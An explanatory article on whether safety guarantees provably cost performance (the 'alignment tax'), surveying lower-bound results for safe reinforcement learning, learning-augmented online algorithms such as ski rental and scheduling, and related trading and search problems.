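# Are there provable lower bounds on the performance cost of safety guarantees?

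## What would it mean to prove that safety costs performance?

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system will stay within some limit. For example, it might show that a robot will never enter a certain room, or that a trading program will lose more than a set sum in at most one year out of a hundred. Such guarantees often reduce performance. A cautious robot takes longer routes, and a cautious language model refuses some harmless requests. Engineers can measure how much performance a particular safe system loses, but showing that the loss was unavoidable requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method in a stated class loses at least a given amount of performance on some instance of the problem. Researchers have proved such bounds for algorithms that rely on predictions, systems that learn by trial and error, statistical estimates and image classifiers, and have more recently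 turned to language models.

The usual term in AI safety is *alignment tax*, which means the extra cost, or lost performance, of a safe AI system compared with the best system built without the safety requirement. Wiktionary's entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial describes two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while alignment is impossible for practical purposes if the tax takes away all of the performance.

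Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback spent aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Nearly all the lower bounds concern lost performance, though some count samples or computing time. Leike also proposed converting lost performance into computation. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

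### The best score under a limit

Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative. This can happen because the tax is measured by comparing two existing models, which need not be the best of their kind. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with an unaligned counterpart and counts the usefulness lost on harmless queries. Measured taxes also vary with the training and the test, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer from them that some loss is unavoidable.

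For a theorem one has to compare the best with the best. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard set-up for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Start with all the policies (rules for choosing actions), keep those that satisfy the safety constraint, and pick the one with the highest expected reward. Write Π for the full set, S for the safe part of it and V for the expected reward. Then

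max of V over S ≤ max of V over Π,

because every policy in S was already available in Π. Adding a constraint can never raise the best achievable score. If a best policy in Π happens to be safe, the two sides are equal and the tax is zero.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% risk of a harmful failure and has two options. Option A earns 10 at a risk of 3%, and option B earns 8 at a risk of 0.5%. The developer has to take B and gives up 2, which is the tax. If someone then invents option C, which earns 10 at a risk of 0.5%, the tax falls to zero under the same limit, because the tax depends on which options are available.

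So the inequality alone shows only that the tax is not negative. To prove that the tax is positive, one must show that C cannot exist, or that nobody can find it even if it does.

The same point can be made with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which one goal cannot be improved without worsening another. A and B both lie on the frontier until someone finds C, which beats them both. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two ways to make a deployment safer. Better methods push the frontier outward, while a larger safety budget gives up more usefulness along the existing frontier. Today's frontier reflects only what people have tried so far, unless there is a lower bound, which is a proof that no method in the class can push the frontier past a certain line.

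The tax can also depend on whether a guarantee holds always, with a stated probability, or on average. If the menu has only A and B, and the developer picks at random, choosing A one time in five and B otherwise, the overall risk is exactly 1%, the expected reward is 8.4, and the tax falls from 2 to 1.6. But one run in five carries a 3% risk, so a developer who wants every run below 1% must always choose B, which brings the tax back to 2. Much of safe reinforcement learning uses limits on averages, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its limit on expected cost is not a guarantee about each separate run.

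### Worst cases and yardsticks

We generally can't expect a method to be at least as good as every rival on every instance. *Lower Bounds*, a set of course notes by Kandasamy, illustrates this with an estimator that always outputs 7, whatever the data. It is useless in general, but no estimator beats it when the truth is 7. Theorists therefore judge a method either by its worst case or by its average over some distribution of instances. The worst-case cost is at least as large as the average cost, so a proof that the average is high also proves that the worst case is high, but a high worst case does not prove a high average.

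A worst-case lower bound means that for every method, there is some instance on which safety reduces performance. That instance may be rare, and it may differ from one method to the next. The bound can therefore hold even if safety leaves performance unchanged on almost every problem that arises in practice.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI optimises average performance whereas alignment has to bound worst-case outcomes, partly because some users will deliberately look for failures. This is a good reason to want a safety guarantee that holds in the worst case, but a much weaker reason to judge the lost reward by its worst case too. A hospital may want a dosing system that never exceeds a safe dose for any patient, and still care mainly about how much this limit worsens treatment for ordinary patients.

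The theorems often measure performance by regret or by competitive ratio. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always making the best allowed choice. The competitive ratio is an algorithm's worst-case cost divided by the cost of the best plan made with full knowledge of the future, so a ratio of 2 means the algorithm's cost is never more than twice that of the best plan. An algorithm that relies on a prediction has two such ratios: consistency, which it guarantees when the prediction is good, and worst-case robustness, which it guarantees however bad the prediction is. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) illustrates the tension between them with the ski-rental problem, where a skier must rent or buy without knowing how long the season will last. Theorists usually treat the two ratios separately and look for the Pareto frontier between them, as *On multiagent online problems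 with predictions* (2025) explains.

Different communities use "robustness" for ideas that overlap only a little, as *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) points out. Worst-case robustness is a cost ratio under bad predictions. Contamination robustness, from statistics, is an estimator's ability to stay accurate when a fraction of its data is corrupted. Perturbation robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone changes the input slightly, for instance by altering a few pixels. A lower bound for one implies nothing about the others without a further argument.

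### Two situations that look the same

Many of the proofs use a two-instance argument, which involves two situations that the system cannot tell apart. A bold action is harmless and earns a high reward in one, but is disastrous in the other. Because the system sees the same thing in both, it will be equally bold in both, so it loses something in at least one of them.

Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, gives the general form, which has two ingredients. One is separation: whatever the system does, its losses in the two situations add up to at least some amount Δ. The other is the overlap between the data that the two situations produce. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 when both situations produce the same data with the same probabilities and 1 when no data set could come from both. Every method then has, in at least one of the two situations,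 an expected loss of at least

(Δ/2) × (1 − TV).

The proof starts with any data set x, which has probability p₀(x) in one situation and p₁(x) in the other. Whatever the system does on seeing x, separation ensures that x adds at least Δ times the smaller of these probabilities to the sum of the two expected losses. Summed over all x, these contributions come to at least Δ × (1 − TV), so the larger expected loss is at least half that. No step depends on how the system works, how large it is or how long it computes, so the bound also holds for a more intelligent system with the same data.

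More data often resolves uncertainty. Kandasamy considers a test of whether a series of noisy measurements has a mean of 0 or of d. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the largest acceptable chance of error, any test needs at least (2σ²/d²) × ln(1/(4δ)) measurements. With σ = 1, d = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, that is 644 measurements. A simple test that compares the sample average with d/2 succeeds with a number of the same order, so the bound is roughly the amount of data needed to resolve the uncertainty in this case.

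In Han's example of corrupted data, by contrast, someone replaces a fraction ε of the measurements and can choose the replacements so that two different means produce exactly the same distribution of data. TV is then 0 for any sample size. The squared error in estimating the mean is of order 1/n + ε², where n is the number of measurements, so more data reduces the 1/n term but not the ε² term.

A system that must stay safe may be unable to run the experiment that would tell the two situations apart. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses a device that may be healthy or worn. Each command earns reward in proportion to its size. On a worn device, it also uses up part of a fixed reserve of heat tolerance. The only evidence of wear comes from how the device responds to commands. Heat and evidence both grow with the square of the command, so a controller that stays within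 the worn device's reserve can collect only a limited amount of evidence, however long it runs.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, commands between 0 and 1, a heat reserve of 10, wear that uses up 0.1 times the squared command each round, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1. A controller could earn 10,000 if the device were known to be healthy, and could safely earn 1,000 if it were known to be worn. Saligrama's bound then implies that any controller which keeps the chance of overheating below one in a hundred million, whether the device is healthy or worn, loses at least about 2,700 on average when the device is healthy. Over longer runs, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In Saligrama's braking problem, by contrast, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, so the controller can repeat the experiment, and the average loss per round shrinks towards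 zero.

### Three questions to put to a theorem

Saligrama distinguishes three levels of reward: the most that any run could earn, safe or not; the most that a safe policy could earn if it knew the truth; and what the learner earns. In the example above, the worn device could earn 10,000 if overheating were allowed, but the best informed safe policy earns 1,000. The safety limit itself causes that loss of 9,000. On the healthy device, the informed safe policy earns the full 10,000, so the whole loss comes from not knowing the device's condition. Both kinds of loss are part of the alignment tax, but regret in this literature usually covers only the loss from not knowing, so a learner can have almost no regret and still incur a large tax.

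A lower bound on regret can also easily be mistaken for a lower bound on the safety tax. Han shows that a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown payoffs must lose an amount of order √T over T plays, even with no safety requirement. To bound the tax, one has to subtract what an unconstrained learner would have lost anyway.

*Would more data, computation or information remove it?* A learning cost is the time, samples or early reward that a system gives up because it does not yet know what is safe. The 644 measurements are a learning cost when a safety decision depends on them. A lasting cost, such as the ε² in the corrupted-data problem or the loss on the healthy device, remains however much data or computation is added, as long as the assumptions hold. An independent wear sensor, or just a maintenance record, would change those assumptions and could end the loss on the healthy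 device, because it supplies evidence without using up heat.

A proof that safety costs performance may depend on an assumption about the world, such as that wear shows up only through commands, or on a restriction on the method. If it depends on a restriction on the method, the result is a method cost, which is proved only for one family of methods and which another family may avoid. Wachi and colleagues describe a shortcut that can produce a method cost. Because the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to work with, some designers instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than that chance. A policy that enters an unsafe region in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps meets a 1% limit on the chance. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the substitute limit of 0.01, so the designer rejects it. Any reward lost this way is due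 to the shortcut, and a method that handled the true probability would not have to lose it.

For language models, the assumption is often about the model's internals. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) assumes that a model represents the relevant features linearly, and derives a Pareto frontier between safety and capability from the angle between two sets of directions in the model's internal representations. The derivation gives no bound for a model that doesn't represent those features linearly.

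## What does it cost to use a predictor while guarding against its errors?

In the ski-rental problem, renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs B. Someone who knew the season would last x days would pay the smaller of x and B. A skier with no forecast can rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B, which never costs more than twice that amount, and no deterministic rule has a lower worst-case ratio of cost to that amount. Companies face the same choice between renting cloud servers on demand and reserving them for a year.

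Now suppose that a machine-learned model forecasts a season of y days, and that the forecast may be badly wrong. A skier who simply follows it buys on the first day if y is at least B, and otherwise rents throughout. This costs as little as possible when the forecast is right, but if the model forecasts a short season and the season is long, there is no limit on the rent. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, looked for rules that use the forecast and still cap the loss, without assuming anything about the forecast's errors. The cap is the safety guarantee, and in exchange for it the skier gives up some performance when the forecast is right.

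### A rule for partial trust

The rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least B, the skier buys at the start of day λB, rounded up. Otherwise, the skier waits until day B/λ to buy. The rule has consistency 1 + λ and worst-case robustness 1 + 1/λ.

With B = 100 and λ = 0.5, a skier who gets a forecast of a long season buys on day 50 after paying 49 in rent, for a total of 149. If the season is long, the best plan costs 100, so the ratio is 1.49. In the worst case, the season ends on day 50, when renting throughout would have cost 50, so the ratio is 2.98. With λ = 0.1, the skier buys on day 10 and pays 109 in total, which is 1.09 times the best plan's cost if the season is long but 10.9 times if it ends that day. As B grows, the ratios approach 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for λ = 0.1.

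Smaller forecast errors do less harm. Kumar and colleagues also proved that the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT), where η is the forecast's error in days and OPT is the best cost. If λ is 0.5, OPT is 100 and the forecast is 20 days off, the ratio is at most 1.9. But the skier has to choose λ before knowing the error, as Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*.

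### Why no fixed rule does better

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that this trade-off is the best possible for fixed rules, and also credits the result to two earlier papers. Suppose the forecast is longer than (1 + λ)B days, and the skier wants to pay at most 1 + λ times the best cost when the forecast is right. Given the forecast, a fixed rule determines the day t on which the skier buys if the season lasts that long.

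First, suppose the forecast is right, so the best plan costs B. Renting all season would cost y, which is more than (1 + λ)B, so the skier has to buy at some point. Buying on day t costs t − 1 in rent plus B for the skis. This stays within (1 + λ)B only if t is at most λB + 1.

Now let an adversary end the season on day t. Until then, the skier has seen the same forecast and the same days of skiing as in the long season, so the skier buys and again pays t − 1 + B. Renting would have cost only t. The ratio is

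(t − 1 + B)/t = 1 + (B − 1)/t ≥ 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. With B = 100 and λ = 0.1, for example, the skier must buy by day 11, and the ratio is at least 10. With B = 10,000 it is at least 10.99.

This two-instance argument also gives the minimum extra cost of any cap. For large B, a fixed rule that never pays more than γ times the best cost must have consistency of at least γ/(γ − 1). When a forecast of a long season is right, a skier therefore pays at least 50% extra with a cap of 3, 10% with a cap of 11, and 1% with a cap of 101. A skier with no cap could believe the forecast and pay nothing extra, so these percentages are the alignment tax in this problem.

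### When the trade-off disappears

The proof depends on a long forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that when the forecast is shorter than B, the skier can plan to buy on day B. This adds no cost if the forecast is right, and the ratio never exceeds 2 − 1/B. The extra cost is also small when the forecast is slightly longer than B. If B is 100 and the forecast is 110 days, a skier can rent for 110 days and buy on day 111. This costs 1.1 times the lowest possible amount if the forecast is right and at most 2.1 times in any season, whereas the rule with λ = 0.1 allows a ratio of nearly 11.

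The trade-off also depends on measuring losses as ratios, and it disappears when loss is measured as the amount of money wasted. If the skier buys on or before day B and the season ends that same day, the waste is B − 1 regardless of the day. So the skier can buy on the first day if the forecast is for a long season and on day B if it is for a short one. This plan loses nothing when the forecast is right and at most B − 1 when it is wrong, and no fixed rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Ratios penalize early purchases more heavily. If B is 100, paying 100 instead of 1 wastes the same amount as paying 149 instead of 50, but the first is 100 times the best possible cost and the second is about 3 times.

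A trade-off in absolute losses can return when the forecast is a probability distribution of unknown quality. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that any algorithm whose extra cost is at most of order √B when the distribution is right can have an extra cost of at least order B log B when the distribution is wrong.

These bounds do not depend on how likely the forecast is to be right. Learning that it is right 99 times in 100 would not reduce the performance loss the cap requires, as long as the cap must also hold when the forecast is wrong. It would help the skier decide whether the cap is worth that loss, which is a question for average-case analysis.

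### What randomness changes

A skier can also draw the purchase day at random, while the adversary has to fix the length of the season without seeing the draw. Consistency β and robustness γ then refer to the expected cost. Wei and Zhang proved that, for large B, every such rule satisfies

β ≥ γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)),

and a randomized rule by Kumar and colleagues achieves this.

The proof turns the problem into a linear program, here a set of linear inequalities that may or may not have a solution. The variables are pᵢ, the probability that the skier chooses day i to buy. In a season of x days, a skier who chooses day i pays i − 1 + B if the season lasts that long and x otherwise, so the expected cost is a weighted sum of the pᵢ. Consistency is therefore one linear inequality, and the cap adds one for each possible season length.

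Wei and Zhang take a forecast of 2B − 1 days and show that only the caps for seasons shorter than B matter. Buying earlier lowers the cost of a long season, so the proof shifts probability towards earlier days until the caps allow no further shift. The caps for short seasons then hold with equality, which determines the probabilities. Each day's probability is 1 + 1/(B − 1) times the previous day's.

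For large B, the chance that the skier has bought by the time the rent totals uB is then (γ − 1)(eᵘ − 1), which reaches 1 when u = ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For a long season, averaging over the purchase day gives an expected cost of γuB at this value of u. The best plan costs B, so the ratio is γu, which is the bound.

For comparison with the fixed rule, let γ = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)), which makes the lowest possible consistency λ/(1 − e^(−λ)). At λ = 0.5, consistency is about 1.27 and γ is about 2.54, both better than the fixed rule's 1.5 and 3. Allowing randomness reduces the extra cost when the forecast is right from 50% to about 22% with a cap of 3, and from 10% to about 5% with a cap of 11. More than half of a fixed rule's extra cost therefore comes from forbidding randomness.

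But the randomized cap is a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the skier's random draw. With B = 100 and a cap of about 3, the randomized rule has a 2% chance of buying on the first day when the forecast is for a long season. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid 100 when renting would have cost 1. If the cap must hold for every draw, the 50% applies again, because each possible purchase day must then satisfy the bound for fixed rules.

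### Advice about what to do

The skier's model forecasts a number, but a model can also recommend actions directly. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (Lu, Ren and Liu, 2026) proves the same trade-off for such advice. In this problem, the points of a network arrive one at a time, along with their links to points already present, and each point has a price. The algorithm must buy at least one end of every link, and it cannot return anything. A city placing devices at junctions to monitor every road has a similar problem. Whenever a point arrives, the advice is to buy either that point or all its neighbours. Following the advice always covers every link, though it may be expensive.

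Wei and Zhang define consistency by comparing the algorithm with the best plan when the forecast is right. Lu and colleagues compare it with the cost of following the advice, whatever its quality. The two definitions agree when the advice is optimal, but Lu and colleagues' newer definition also requires the algorithm to stay close to the cost of following mediocre advice.

Even under this more general definition, the numbers are the same as in ski rental. A deterministic algorithm achieves 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ on any network. A randomized one achieves λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) on bipartite networks, where every link joins a newly arriving point to one known from the start. Lu and colleagues proved that both trade-offs are optimal.

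The lower bounds use a star-shaped network with a centre that costs 1. Outer points arrive one by one, each costing a tiny amount, and the advice is always to buy the centre. Buying outer points is like renting skis, and buying the centre is like buying them. If the algorithm buys the centre too early and no more points arrive, it exceeds its cap. If points keep arriving, it must eventually buy the centre, and a deterministic algorithm with a cap of 1 + 1/λ will by then have spent about λ on outer points. Its total cost is therefore about 1 + λ, whereas following the advice would have cost 1.

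### Cheaper caps in scheduling

Job scheduling also has a trade-off, but a cap reduces performance much less. One machine has to run n jobs of unknown length, and it can pause and resume them to minimize the sum of their finishing times. If the lengths are known, it is best to run the shortest job first. Without forecasts, the best deterministic method shares the machine equally among the unfinished jobs and has a worst-case ratio of 2n/(n + 1).

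Wei and Zhang solved the case of two jobs exactly. Suppose the forecast is that both jobs have length 1. If the forecast is right, the lowest possible sum of finishing times is 1 + 2 = 3. Let d be the amount of work the machine has done on the second job when the first one finishes. The jobs then finish at times 1 + d and 2, for a total of 3 + d, so a consistency of 1 + λ requires d to be at most 3λ.

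Suppose the second job was only slightly longer than d. The algorithm could not have detected this earlier, so both jobs finish at about time 1 + d, for a total of 2 + 2d. Running the shorter job first would have given d + (1 + d) = 1 + 2d. The ratio is 1 + 1/(1 + 2d), which is at least 1 + 1/(1 + 6λ). Wei and Zhang gave an algorithm that achieves this bound for every λ between 0 and 1/3. It shares the machine equally until it has used up the delay that consistency allows, then runs the jobs in the predicted order, and returns to equal sharing if it detects an error. At λ = 0.1 the two ratios are 1.1 and about 1.63. Even complete trust in the forecast at most doubles the total completion time here, whereas in ski rental the loss has no limit.

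For n jobs, they proved that the worst-case robustness is at least

(n + n(n + 1)λ) / (1 + λ(n + 1)(n + 2)/2).

At λ = 0 the bound equals n, so an algorithm that must be perfect when the forecast is right can do n times as badly as the best plan when the forecast is wrong. The bound is exact at λ = 0 and at the other end of the range, where the algorithm ignores the forecast. Between those ends, the best known guarantee was far from the bound. At consistency 1.1, the bound is at most about 2.8 for any number of jobs, while the best known algorithm guaranteed only 11.

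Two papers from October 2026 closed most of this gap. Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, showed that the older bound is too low for five or more jobs. In Wei and Zhang's proof, the adversary reveals the error when the first job finishes. An algorithm that prepares only for that moment has by then deviated from the forecast as far as consistency allows, so an adversary who waits slightly longer can do more damage. By letting the adversary choose among several moments, Li and colleagues obtained upper and lower bounds that differ by at most a factor of 3/2 for any number of jobs.

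Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, found the exact frontier for deterministic algorithms when there may be any number of jobs. Their proof extends the adversary's choice to every moment of the run. All the unfinished jobs might be about to end, so an algorithm with a cap of R must always have a cost so far of at most R times the best cost for that case. Their algorithm follows the predicted order as closely as this condition permits, and its consistency is

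c(R) = R × (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))).

No deterministic algorithm with the same cap has a lower consistency. At consistency 1.1, the lowest possible cap is about 3.6, so most of the earlier cap of 11 was due to the method.

The table gives the lowest possible extra cost under each of three caps when the forecast is right. The ski-rental figures are for large B and the hardest forecasts, and the scheduling figures are for the worst case over the number of jobs.

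| Cap on the worst-case ratio | Ski rental, fixed rule | Ski rental, randomized rule | Scheduling, deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 11 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

When the cap is loose, doubling it roughly halves the performance lost when the forecast is correct in ski rental, but divides that loss by four in scheduling. Randomness helps in scheduling too, if the forecast includes the jobs' lengths as well as their order. When the consistency is close to 1, a randomized algorithm by Benomar and Perchet lowers the cap by a further factor of about 1.7, though again only on average over its random choices. Nobody yet knows the exact tradeoff for randomized scheduling.

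## When does protection against a bad predictor become cheap?

A skier who buys skis makes one decision and cannot get the money back, but many systems make a long series of decisions and can change course. For example, a company that runs a program in one of several data centres pays the local price of electricity every hour, and pays again whenever it moves the program. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a metrical task system. It has a set of states and a distance between each pair. At each step, the decision-maker learns the current cost of every state, but not the later costs, and chooses one. The cost of that step is the chosen state's current cost plus the distance moved.

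Suppose a model recommends a state at every step. Its advice may be excellent, but it comes with no guarantee. A fallback algorithm ignores the advice and has a proven competitive ratio C, which can be large (with n states, the best deterministic ratio is 2n − 1). A cautious system can simulate both and follow one at a time, incurring a movement cost when it switches to the other's state.

### Switching between advice and a fallback

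Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, analysed two ways to switch between the advice and a fallback. The deterministic one follows the advice until its total cost passes a budget, then follows the fallback, and keeps alternating, doubling the budget at each switch. Its total cost is never more than 9 times that of the advice alone or the fallback alone, whichever is lower, but this bound allows a ninefold cost even when the advice is perfect.

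The randomized method gives each algorithm a probability and shifts probability away from the one that has been costing more. If D is the greatest distance between two states, the expected cost is at most

min{(1 + ε) × advice cost, (1 + ε) × C × optimum} + O(D/ε),

where the designer chooses ε and the O hides a constant factor.

Suppose the advice costs 100,000, D is 10 and ε is 0.01. The first part of the overhead adds 1,000 and the second, additive part adds another 1,000, so the overhead is about 2%, up to constants. If the run is a hundred times longer, the additive part falls to 0.01% of the total. A designer who knows in advance that the run will be that long can also lower ε to 0.001, which cuts the whole overhead to about 0.2%. The overhead is a cost of learning, and its share of the total shrinks on longer runs if ε is lowered to match. In return, the system gets a cap almost as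 good as the fallback's own guarantee, though only on average over its random choices.

This doesn't contradict the ski-rental frontier, because the best ski-rental plan never costs more than B, and an additive term of order B/ε would exceed that.

### When the way back keeps getting longer

The additive term is useless if D is unbounded. Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, proved that in this case any algorithm with a consistency of 1 + ε, even a randomized one, has a worst-case robustness of 2^Ω(1/ε), which is exponential in 1/ε.

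In their proof, the states lie at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, and the system starts at 1. At step t, every state except 0 and 2ᵗ has infinite cost. The advice is always to go right, to 2ᵗ. The best plan is to move to 0 at the first step and stay there, for a total cost of 1.

The system cannot just move to state 0, because the advice may turn out to be right. The next step could make the cost of state 0 infinite too, and the run could then end. Following the advice would have cost 2ᵗ − 1. A system that followed it until step t and then moved to 0 would have incurred the same cost, plus another 2ᵗ to move back, for a total about double that of the advice. To stay within a factor of 1 + ε of the advice's cost, the system can move a probability of only about ε/2 to state 0 at each step. It therefore needs about 2/ε steps to abandon the advice completely, and the distance doubles at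 each step.

Adding up the expected costs gives a worst-case ratio of at least ε × 2^(2/ε) − 1 − ε. If the skier may pay up to 20% extra when the advice is good, the worst-case ratio is at least about 204. At 10% extra, it is at least about 105,000, whereas a skier with a fixed rule can guarantee a ratio of at most 11.

Christianson and colleagues also gave an algorithm, DART, that matches the bound up to constants in the exponent. It shifts probability towards the fallback as the advice accumulates cost, and does so more slowly when the advice and the fallback are far apart. If the distance between them never exceeds D, DART's worst-case cost is only of order C/ε times the optimum, plus a term of order D/ε. Its cost also stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the advice's cost with no additive term, which matters in short runs. In the earlier example, if the advice had a cost of 1,000, the older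 method's additive term would double the total cost.

The trade-off is also milder in the k-server problem, where one of k vehicles must travel to each request as it arrives. DART achieves a worst-case ratio of order k/ε, even on an unbounded map. A vehicle that moves only to answer requests is always at its starting point or at the site of an earlier request, and the best plan had to send a vehicle to those sites too. The distance between two such fleets is therefore at most k times the distance the best plan has travelled. Nobody had a matching lower bound, so the true trade-off may be milder still. Zhao and colleagues note that many results for complex allocation and scheduling problems are upper bounds only.

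### Is reversibility what matters?

It is tempting to conclude that protection is cheap when decisions are reversible and expensive when they are final. Ali (2026), in *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions*, studied a problem that puts this to the test. Each of k drivers can take one passenger, passengers appear one at a time, and every assignment is final. A model recommends a driver for each passenger. On a straight road, any deterministic algorithm with consistency 1 + ε has a worst-case ratio of at least

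1 + 4/ε + 8/ε² + … + 2ᵏ/ε^(k−1).

At 10% extra, that is 41 for two drivers, 841 for three and 16,841 for four. So far, this supports the simple reading.

But Ali proved that randomized algorithms can keep the cap within roughly e^(2/ε) times the best ratio achievable without advice, regardless of the number of drivers. The same theorem covers metrical task systems, in which the system can reverse any move at additional cost. Both problems meet one condition: the cost of switching from the advice's position to the fallback's never exceeds the total cost the two have incurred so far. A dispatcher cannot undo an assignment, but can make up for it by assigning later passengers differently. No method that relies on this condition alone can reduce the 2 in the exponent.

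The performance cost of protection depends on how large the cost of changing course can become relative to the total cost so far. Protection adds almost nothing when the cost of changing course stays fixed as the total grows, but it can add an exponential cost when the two grow together. A final decision is harmless if later ones can compensate for it at little cost. Permanent harm is the extreme case, because the system cannot be restored at any cost.

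Some tasks involve both kinds of decision. In *Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (2024), Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues studied computing jobs that can move between data centres but must finish by a deadline. They proved a limit on the trade-off for this task too, and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

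### Forecasts that are slightly wrong

Most forecasts are neither perfect nor arbitrarily bad, and some algorithms that look ideal at both ends do badly in between.

A trader has to sell an asset while prices between 1 and θ appear one at a time, and has a forecast of the highest price. In one-max search the trader sells everything at one price, while one-way trading allows selling in parts. In both problems, the trader sells whatever is left at the last price. The guarantees below are shares of the best possible revenue, so higher is better.

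*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) derives the best possible tradeoff between performance when the forecast is right and when it is wrong, both for selling an asset all at once and for selling it in parts. With θ = 100, a trader who must sell all at once and wants at least 55% when the forecast is right can be sure of only 1.8% when it is wrong. Selling in parts raises that guarantee to 20%, because each irreversible step is smaller.

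However, an arbitrarily small forecast error can reduce the 55% guarantee to its worst-case value of 20%. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 proof by Elenter and colleagues that every algorithm on the one-way trading frontier has this weakness. To do as well as possible when the forecast is right, the trader must sell only what the cap requires until the price reaches the forecast. If the price peaks a cent below the forecast, the trader is still holding the rest when the price collapses. An algorithm whose guarantee declines gradually as the error grows must therefore accept a worse guarantee than the frontier allows, either when the forecast is right or in the worst case.

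Protecting against a bad forecast is easier in one-max search. Suppose again that θ = 100, with guarantees of 50% for a correct forecast and 2% for a wrong one. Sun and colleagues' rule waits for a price of at least 50 whenever the forecast is 50 or more. If the forecast is 50 and the price peaks at 49.99, the trader rejects that price and may end up selling at 1. For forecasts just under 50, the same rule accepts about 25.5, so the loss comes from the jump in the acceptance price at a forecast of 50.

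Benomar and colleagues removed the jump by making the acceptance price rise linearly with the forecast, from 2 at a forecast of 2 to 50 at a forecast of 100. Both guarantees stay the same. A forecast off by 1% now lowers the 50% to about 48%, and one off by 10% lowers it to about 31%. They also proved that, in this example, no algorithm on the frontier can have a guarantee of this form that declines more slowly as the error grows.

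The two headline guarantees do not show that the new rule can do worse than the old one when the forecast is correct. If the forecast is 50 and exactly right, the trader gets the full 50 under the old rule but may get only 25.5 under the new one. Smoothness also becomes harder to achieve as the trader demands more from a correct forecast. If the guarantee for a correct forecast is 90% instead of 50%, the new rule's guarantee drops to about 59% after an error of 1%.

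Randomness can also make a rule less sensitive to small forecast errors. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), by Benomar and Perchet, studies a searcher who walks back and forth along an endless line to find a hidden target. A known rule on the frontier guarantees a walk of at most 2 times the target's distance if the forecast of its position is right, and at most 10 times in any case. But the searcher turns round exactly at the predicted spot, so if the target is one step farther on, the walk can be the full 10 times its distance. Benomar and Perchet made the searcher aim beyond the forecast by a random margin. With one setting of the margin, the guarantee for a correct forecast weakens from 2 to an expected ratio of 2.5, but the expected ratio is at most 2.82 for a target 1% farther away, and the cap of 10 still holds for every random draw.

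### When errors are random

The ski-rental frontier ignores how often the forecast is right. Benomar and Perchet assumed that the forecast falls on the correct side of B with probability Q, and bounded the average cost ratio for the worst-case season.

At Q = 0.99, their best rule has an average ratio of at most about 1.105. When the forecast is for a long season, it rents for about B/10 days before buying, which gives it a worst-case ratio of about 11.5. A skier with B = 100 who fully trusted every forecast of a long season would have an average ratio of 1.99 in a one-day season, because the 1% of forecasts that were wrong would each lead to a cost of 100 times the optimum. This amount of protection therefore lowers the average cost here.

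However, the rule with the best average is not smooth. If the forecast is slightly below B and the season lasts slightly longer than B, the skier buys on day B and pays twice the optimum. Buying later after a short forecast makes performance decline more gradually as the forecast error grows, but raises the bound on the average.

Random errors also reduce the losses in trading. If the forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10% of the true peak, Benomar and colleagues' bound gives an expected share of about 40% in the example above, compared with 31% if the error is always the full 10%.

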